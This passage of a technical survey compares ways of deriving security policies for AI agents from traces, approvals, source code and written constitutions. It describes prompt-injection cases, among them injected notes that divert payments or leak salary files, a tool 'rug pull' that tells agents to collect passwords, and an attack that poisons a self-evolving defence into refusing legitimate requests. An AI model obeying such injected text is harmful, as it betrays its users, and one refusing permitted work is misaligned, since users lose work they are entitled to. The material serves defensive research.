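| All the new traces | Original tasks | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| Four fifths of the original traces | The remaining fifth | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
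| All the original traces | The same traces | Not reported | 95.1% / 94.3% |

(In the third row, the classifier also learned from a tenth of the new traces, because the original ones were too few.)

On the new traces, the judge had to decide only 3.1% of the actions with the trained classifier, against 31% with the handwritten checks. But on the original tasks, a system trained on the new traces stopped more than a third of the legitimate runs with the classifier and about a fifth with the handwritten checks. Sequeira and colleagues attribute these stops mainly to the wording of the requests. The original tasks often leave important details to the agent, as in an instruction to read `payments.txt` and pay the bill, while most requests in the new collection state at least one, such as the account number. The classifier therefore classifies a legitimate payment as an attack when the account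 number comes entirely from a file.

Sequeira and colleagues consider the more detailed requests more realistic but offer no data on how people write to their agents. If an operator's users write less detailed requests, the second row is a better guide than the first. The drop is large given that only the tasks changed, not the agents or their tools.

The figures in the last row, which also appear in the paper's abstract, come from testing the system on the traces it learned from. Sequeira and colleagues defend this as a fair comparison with Progent and CaMeL, two defences whose policies also draw on the full description of the tools and data. This test measures how well Agent-Sentry can separate runs it has already seen. The third row is better evidence of whether it will recognise new legitimate requests. In that row, the version with handwritten checks allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs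 and blocked 93.2% of attacks, while Progent, which enforces explicit rules for each agent, allowed 93.7% and blocked 88.4%.

The results hold up better when the wording of an attack changes. Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks across three styles of injected instruction. This fits its design, since the first layer checks where values came from and does not use the attacker's phrasing.

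### Rules from approvals in coding agents

Commercial products learn from sessions in a simpler way. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user before it runs most commands. For the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt with an option to stop asking about `npm test *`. If the user chooses this option, Claude Code saves the rule for future sessions in the same project.

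The asterisk stands for any further text, so approving one command also allows others that match the rule. The rule restricts only the command's text, not what the tests do when they run. Other patterns are much riskier. Anthropic warns that `devbox run *`, meant for commands inside a development environment, would also approve `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. Claude Code offers to save a rule only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Audit2allow's rules don't show this, since they name a type without listing the files.

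Saved approvals accumulate, as Nadel describes in *Learning In Public*. After a period of granting permissions too freely, the settings file was full of redundant and unnecessary commands, and perhaps some "quasi-malicious" ones. Nadel then asked Claude Code to clean up its own list of permissions.

Claude Code can also generate rules from past sessions. The command `/fewer-permission-prompts`, which Anthropic released in April 2026 according to the blog danielart, works much like a learning tool with a frequency threshold. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* lists the steps:

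1. Claude Code reads up to 50 recent sessions from all the user's projects.
2. It counts shell commands and calls to external tools.
3. It keeps only those that read data, leaving out any that could run arbitrary code or that need no approval anyway.
4. It proposes up to 20 that occurred at least three times.
5. It adds them to the current project's settings.

A threshold does less harm here than in an enforced Unix policy. If it excludes a rare but legitimate command, Claude Code asks the user, whereas the Unix policy would make a certificate renewal at night fail. But the sessions come from all projects and the rules apply to one, so a command that was harmless in a hobby project may run without approval in a project with confidential data.

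The open-source add-on *permissions-from-transcripts*, by axiomantic, proposes rules from sessions that ran with permission checks switched off, which is equivalent to recording mode. It sorts the recorded commands by how safe they are and leaves a person to decide which rules to accept. With `/fewer-permission-prompts`, by contrast, a user will have approved many of the recorded commands, though perhaps carelessly.

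Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can propose a rule when it asks to run a command outside its sandbox. A rule consists of the first words of the command, such as `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. When the user adds a command to the list of allowed commands, Codex writes the rule to a file that applies to all of that user's work. OpenAI's *Rules* tells users to review the suggested words carefully, which is good advice because Codex is drafting rules for its own permissions.

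Codex rules can include examples of commands that they should and should not match, and Codex checks the rules against these examples when it loads the file. A person can therefore state in advance what a rule must not permit. Neither AppArmor's prompts nor audit2allow collects such examples.

Fewer users may now build up such lists. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that a classifier reviews actions in place of the user on most subscription plans. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. In auto mode, the command `/auto-mode-setup` uses past sessions to draft a description of the systems the user trusts, which, according to Anthropic, the user reviews before saving.

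### Sandboxes and cloud gateways

The sandbox nono, which confines agents and the programs they start, had a learning command, `nono learn`, similar to AppArmor's complain mode. The command ran a program with full access to the system, recorded the files and network connections it used, and offered to save them as a profile. nono's source code now marks the command as deprecated. Its replacement, `nono run`, keeps the program confined, reports what the sandbox blocked, and offers to add the blocked paths to the profile.

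This avoids a period without protection, and an attack during the run can't read files outside the profile. But as in SELinux's enforcing mode, one refusal can hide the accesses that would have followed. Each approval adds new paths to the profile. The older command's prompt defaults to "yes" for ordinary additions and "no" for those that would override a policy. According to its description on GitHub, nono can also run each tool in its own sandbox. For example, an agent may start the version-control program git, while git can reach only the project and a few other files.

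Amazon's AgentCore gateway, which checks agents' tool calls in the cloud, can record its decisions on calls but does not learn policies from them. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, it records whether its policies would have allowed each call, and AWS recommends this mode for testing policies before enforcing them. Developers can describe rules in plain English. According to AWS, the service then drafts formal policies, checks them against the tools' definitions and flags any that seem too broad or too narrow.

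An operator can also apply `LOG_ONLY` to a single policy. According to AWS, the gateway then evaluates that policy alongside the active ones and reports its result separately, while the active policies still determine whether a call is allowed. An operator could therefore test a stricter policy on weeks of real tool calls while the old one stays in force. AppArmor's complain mode, by contrast, stops enforcing the profile while it records.

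## Whether past tool calls show what an agent should be allowed to do

Suppose an operator records the office agent for a month and then permits only what it did. The case for this policy rests on four premises:

1. The agent behaves regularly enough for one month's calls to represent later ones.
2. The trace is clean, meaning that no attacker caused any of the calls in it.
3. A call that was right once will be right again.
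4. The agent's behaviour stays the same after the recording ends.

A policy learned for a web server depends on the same premises, but the first and last are easier to defend because the server's code is fixed.

### Regular behaviour

Sequeira and colleagues defend the first premise for agents built for one purpose. An email agent could forward a message and then delete it. Users rarely ask for that combination, but an attacker might, to steal a message and hide the theft. They compare limiting an agent to its usual behaviour with removing unused code from a program. They exclude general-purpose assistants such as Alexa.

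Coding agents are a harder case. Wang and Zheng (2026), who present a sandbox for the commands such agents run in *Sandlock*, object that "Agent behavior is generated, not known in advance". Their example is an agent that installs a project's packages and then runs its tests. The installation needs network access and permission to write to the package folder, but the tests should have neither. A single policy learned from the whole session would give the tests both.

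*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem across tasks. A user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and later asks for a summary of that issue. The comment requires write access and the summary doesn't. A policy learned from both tasks would let the agent write while it summarises, so an instruction hidden in the issue could make it misuse that access. The tightest policy therefore can't be determined until the user states the task.

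This objection is strong against a learned policy meant to fit every step, but weaker against one that sets an outer limit. In Sandlock itself, the kernel enforces fixed rules for folders and network ports, and a supervisor program makes decisions that depend on the moment, such as cutting off the network when the test program starts. An operator could learn the fixed rules from a trace and write the supervisor's rules by hand.

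One measure of an agent's regularity is the share of its legitimate runs that are rejected for using tools in an unrecorded order. AgentGuardian rejected 5% of legitimate runs for this reason. Another measure is the share of recorded tasks that contain a call found in no other task, which is the Good–Turing estimate applied to tasks. Past tool calls plausibly show what an agent should be allowed to do if it only answers questions about invoices. For a coding agent that writes new commands all day, they show little more than which folders and servers it should be allowed to use.

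### Clean traces

Abaev and colleagues require valid user inputs during staging. That is not enough for an agent that reads email or web pages, because outsiders write part of its input even when every user is honest. If a web page tells the agent to forward a file and the agent obeys, the trace contains an ordinary `send_email` call.

How often agents follow injected instructions depends heavily on the model. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested undefended agents with two injected instructions, eight times each. Agents followed them in 15 of 16 trials with Nemotron and 13 of 16 with gpt-oss-120b. Agents using GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did, although 0 of 16 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that attacks on undefended agents in AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time with a Gemma model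 and 44.1% with a Llama model. All these rates are for runs that contain an attack, and such runs are presumably a small minority in ordinary use.

Recording in isolation works fairly well for servers but less well for agents, because an email agent has little to do without outside email. An operator could instead delete every recorded call whose arguments came from untrusted content, but this would also delete legitimate payments of bills that arrived by email. Agent-Sentry's developers could label the calls that attacks caused because they had planted the attacks themselves, but an operator with a month of live traces doesn't have those labels.

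### A defence that learned too much from one attack

Some systems learn from attacks in the record. SED (Self-Evolving Defense) learns refusal rules instead of permissions. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, a model writes a rule against it, which SED gives to the agent in later tasks.

Noor and Jiang tested whether an attacker could use this process to make the defence refuse legitimate work. Their agent ran on Nemotron in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. They gave it five legitimate requests to add or invite people and repeated the set ten times. When SED had learned only from its normal operation, the agent completed all 50 requests. After SED had also learned from one successful injection, the agent completed 18, and at least one request failed in every repetition. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the original attack failed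 in all 60 attempts.

The attack used untrusted text to make the agent add an outsider. A good rule would have refused such requests when they came from untrusted text, but SED sometimes wrote a rule that treated adding people as unsafe in general. An attack during an AppArmor training run has the opposite effect and makes the policy too permissive, though in both cases a tool writes a general rule from one event. An overly strict policy is easier to notice because users complain, but it still suits an attacker who only wants to disrupt a team's work. Later normal use brought the success rate back to only 60–65% because the rule stayed in SED's memory.

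Noor and Jiang tried two repairs. One gives the model that writes the rule a matching example of legitimate behaviour. The other, a broadness check, has a model invent eight legitimate requests of the same kind. If the new rule would refuse them, or does not distinguish the user's own requests from those in untrusted content, the check sends the rule back for rewriting, at most twice. The table shows the share of legitimate requests that succeeded in this second experiment. Its poisoned baseline for Nemotron was 52% instead of 36%.

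| | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness check | 88% | 60% |
| Without the attack | 100% | 100% |

(For gpt-oss-120b, the figures cover only the requests that it handles reliably without the attack.)

Which repair works better depends on the model, but the broadness check doesn't need a person to supply the example. Of the 25 rules the check examined for Nemotron, 15 were already narrow enough, 9 became so after rewriting and 1 stayed too broad. Some refusals remained even under well-written rules, because SED relies on the agent's own model to apply them, and the model sometimes refused a legitimate request because it resembled the attack.

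Both repairs give the learner examples that a rule should not cover. These are much easier to find for refusal rules than for permissions. An operator can test a refusal rule with the legitimate requests that users produce every day, but testing a permission requires examples of what an attacker might do with it.

SED also wrote unnecessary restrictions without any attack, because its judge sometimes classified legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens. Their study covers only one defence and one kind of action. The attack also works only if the agent follows the injected instruction, so SED would have had nothing to learn from with GLM-5.3 or Kimi-K3.

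### Permitted tools, forbidden uses

Even a clean trace doesn't show that a call will be right next time. In an example from *MetaPermit* (2026), Alice asks an agent to refund Bob's transaction. The list of transactions contains a note from an attacker, Eve, that tells the agent to send Eve $1,500. The refund and the theft both use the `send_money` tool, so a policy that permits the tool by name permits both. A policy that permits payments only to past recipients stops the payment to Eve, but also stops the first refund to every new customer.

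Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a test around such cases. They define three kinds of violation: the agent uses a forbidden tool, it breaks a condition on the call (such as a $500 limit on transfers), or it reaches a resource outside its permission (such as another customer's record). Every violating case in their test set is of the second or third kind, so the tool is always permitted. They wrote some requests that lead an agent to break a rule and others that comply, then gave them to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. The table covers 535 episodes of each type. The last row shows results for a separate guard, a smaller model that they trained on examples of compliant and violating calls.

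| | Episodes in which a violating call ran | Legitimate episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not told the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Agent not told the policy, calls checked by the trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |

A learned list of permitted tools would leave the first row unchanged. Shang and colleagues designed the cases that way, so their test doesn't measure how often real violations use permitted tools. But the gap is common in practice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks that all control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in a call by default.

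The usual reply is to check more than the tool's name. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues suggest that a search tool may use untrusted web content, while a tool that sends email or changes a database should require arguments from the user's request, verified results or an explicit approval. In MetaPermit, a model describes each call in a few fixed terms, including whether it matches the user's request, and a fixed policy then decides whether to allow it. In the example, the policy refuses the transfer to Eve, and the agent then refunds Bob.

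Checks on arguments have limits too. NOMOS turns written policies into rules for tool calls. With these rules in place, no attack on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded by the benchmark's measure. Injected instructions still diverted payments to known payees, which the benchmark does not count as a successful attack. In another case, a Llama agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named, which the written policy did not forbid. A recipient list learned from past calls would have allowed both, since such a list contains known payees.

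A sequence of calls can also do harm even if each call is permitted. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) points out that when calls are checked one at a time, an attacker who can use such a sequence need not defeat any of the checks. The office agent may have read salary files for a manager on Monday and emailed a supplier on Tuesday. If the policy permits both calls, an injected instruction can combine them on Wednesday to leak the salaries. Garfinkel's two confined programs could leak secrets together in the same way.

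Wang and Zheng propose dividing the task into stages with different permissions. One stage reads untrusted content without network access, and another uses the network but never receives that content. This protects the salary files even if the agent has been fooled, but somebody has to design the stages, and a trace of an agent that did everything in one stage doesn't show where to divide the work.

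### Behaviour after the recording

A change of prompt can alter an agent's tool calls as much as a new release alters a program's system calls. In the test by Shang and colleagues, adding the policy to the prompt prevented most of the calls that violated it, with the same model and tools. An access policy learned before that change would still permit many calls that the agent had mostly stopped making, and an intruder could use them.

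Changing the model can also change how an agent behaves. Injected instructions that led Nemotron to act in nearly every trial had no effect on GLM-5.3, and AgentGuardian's agents made far more planning errors with GPT-4o mini than with GPT-4.1. Results can vary even when the model stays the same. Noor and Jiang set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero and still got 36% and 52% in two batches of what was meant to be the same experiment. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so chance may explain part of the difference.

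Tools can also change. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well until people trust it and its description then changes. In the paper's example, a weather tool's description changes after the third call and instructs the agent to read a configuration file and collect the passwords for other services, so a trace of the first three calls would look normal.

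All this evidence is indirect. Most of it concerns attacks, forbidden requests or planning errors, whereas a learned policy has to fit legitimate calls. A direct test would give two models the same legitimate tasks and compare the calls they make. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how often a policy learned from an old model would block a new model's legitimate calls.

Sequeira and colleagues say that their system extends to new tools, agents and models "without re-engineering". That claim is about the software, which an operator could keep, but the traces would still have to come from the new agent or at least be checked against it. The best remedy is probably to compare runs from before and after the change, as for ordinary programs. This is fairly easy for agents because the tasks are short written requests, but each request should be run several times because it can lead to different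 calls.

### Rules that wait for evidence

A single recorded event may be a poor basis for a rule, so a system can require more evidence before a rule takes effect. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gets this evidence from feedback on past decisions, with each recorded action labelled as one the system should have allowed or refused. It describes every action by fields such as the actor, the type of data, the recipient and the tool. A rule combines conditions on these fields with a decision, for example to refuse when the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation.

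When the feedback shows mistakes, the system changes its rules in three steps:

1. A language model proposes edits, such as adding a rule, deleting one or splitting a broad rule into narrower ones.
2. A conventional program rejects any set of rules that is malformed or contains a conflict, meaning two rules that apply to the same action and decide differently. It also runs the candidates on actions that the old rules judged correctly, so the search can weigh the mistakes repaired against the new ones introduced.
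3. An accepted rule takes effect only after enough feedback supports it, and loses its effect if later feedback contradicts it.

The third step should address the weakness that Noor and Jiang found, because a single attack should rarely supply enough evidence for a rule. This is a prediction, since Noor and Jiang tested only SED. Nguyen and colleagues report that VEPA beat the alternatives they tested on three benchmarks, including in tests with some false feedback. Their main scores cover only the actions to which an active rule applies. When no rule applies, the formal policy gives no decision, so something else has to decide whether to allow the action.

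VEPA's waiting period has the same drawback as a frequency threshold, because a yearly task would produce only one piece of evidence a year for its rule. The system also depends on the labels and on a language model that translates free text into the fields. Nguyen and colleagues state that the guarantees begin only after this translation. If the model records an outside recipient as an internal one, the rule for confidential data will not apply.

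### Permissions from a tool's source code

An agent has no fixed program to analyse, but its tools are fixed programs. Bühler and colleagues use this to confine MCP servers, programs that supply tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. These servers often run with all the rights of the user who started them. The researchers' system, AgentBound, gives each server a manifest, a list of general permissions such as reading files or connecting to the network, and runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. The user then approves the specific folders and network addresses.

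A language model drafts the manifest from the server's source code and documentation, without a training run. It writes five drafts, and a second model merges them. Bühler and colleagues tested the result in two ways:

- They sent manifests to the developers of 96 popular servers and report 80.9% accuracy. Only 21 developers gave a clear verdict, though, and 17 of them accepted the manifest. The developers of 71 servers did not reply.
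- They wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two agreed on 787 of 816 decisions about whether a server needs a permission. Most servers need few of the possible permissions, so many of these decisions were easy. The manifests matched completely for 28 servers.

Confining the tools avoids much of the argument about regularity, because a server's code changes only when somebody updates it. The code supplies only part of the policy, as with the installer by Rajagopalan and colleagues. It shows that a server reads files, and the user specifies which ones.

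In one test, AgentBound blocked a malicious version of a Google Maps server from connecting to a different address, using a manifest derived from the original, harmless version. Had Bühler and colleagues derived the manifest from the malicious code, it might have listed the malicious address as required. The method therefore assumes clean source code, much as learning from past behaviour assumes clean training data. A user who read the list of addresses might notice the malicious one.

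AgentBound cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions it enforces. One malicious server's description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server. The payment server was allowed to make payments, so AgentBound let the transfer through.

### Rules from a written statement of intent

Niels Provos, who also wrote Systrace, has built IronCurtain, a system for AI agents that derives its rules from what the owner wants instead of from what the agent did. Help Net Security reported its release in February 2026 (*IronCurtain*, 2026). In that article, Provos explains that most people find security policies too hard to write and end up permitting everything. The owner therefore writes a "constitution" in plain English, and a language model compiles it into rules before the agent starts. Provos does not let the model enforce the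 policy, because a model that blocks a dangerous action today might approve it tomorrow.

For example, the owner may write that the agent can do read-only work with git inside its own folder but must ask before contacting any remote server. IronCurtain's documentation shows the resulting rules:

| Tool | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `git_status` | Allow | The directory is inside the agent's folder |
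| `git_diff` | Allow | The directory is inside the agent's folder |
| `git_push` | Ask the user | None |

IronCurtain refuses any call without a matching rule. Before it accepts the rules, it generates test cases from the constitution and runs them. If any fail, a model examines the failures and repairs the rules in up to two rounds. If the tests still fail, IronCurtain rejects the policy.

Provos's announcement of IronCurtain and the project's website and documentation don't mention Systrace, but the two systems are similar. Both check a program's actions before they take effect, and both can pause to ask the user about a call that the policy doesn't settle. The main technical difference is what their rules can test. Systrace's rules concern files and network addresses, whereas an IronCurtain rule can test whether an email's recipient is among the user's contacts.

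Rules derived from a written statement don't depend on regular behaviour or a clean trace, and they don't go out of date when the model changes. But an attacker can still misuse a call that the rules permit. IronCurtain's sample constitution lets the agent email the user's contacts without asking, so an injected instruction could make the agent send a private file to one of them. IronCurtain applies the same constitution to every task, but the project plans narrower policies for individual tasks, under which a request to tidy a folder would give no access to email.

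The translation from English can also go wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can directly check whether a formal policy matches its source in ordinary language, because the source is ambiguous. IronCurtain's rules and test cases come from the same constitution, so a misreading could affect both. Its documentation tells users to read the compiled rules, which are short enough for this to be realistic. Provos and the project describe the system as a research prototype and don't report how often the rules differ from what their owners meant.

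IronCurtain gives records of behaviour a smaller role. It logs every decision, and according to the project, the user's answers to its questions can feed back into the constitution over time. An answer about a specific call is better evidence of what the owner wants than the call alone. But the documentation warns that too many questions lead to habitual approval. A constitution updated from such answers would have the same fault as the AppArmor profiles of participants who clicked "Allow" as fast as they could.
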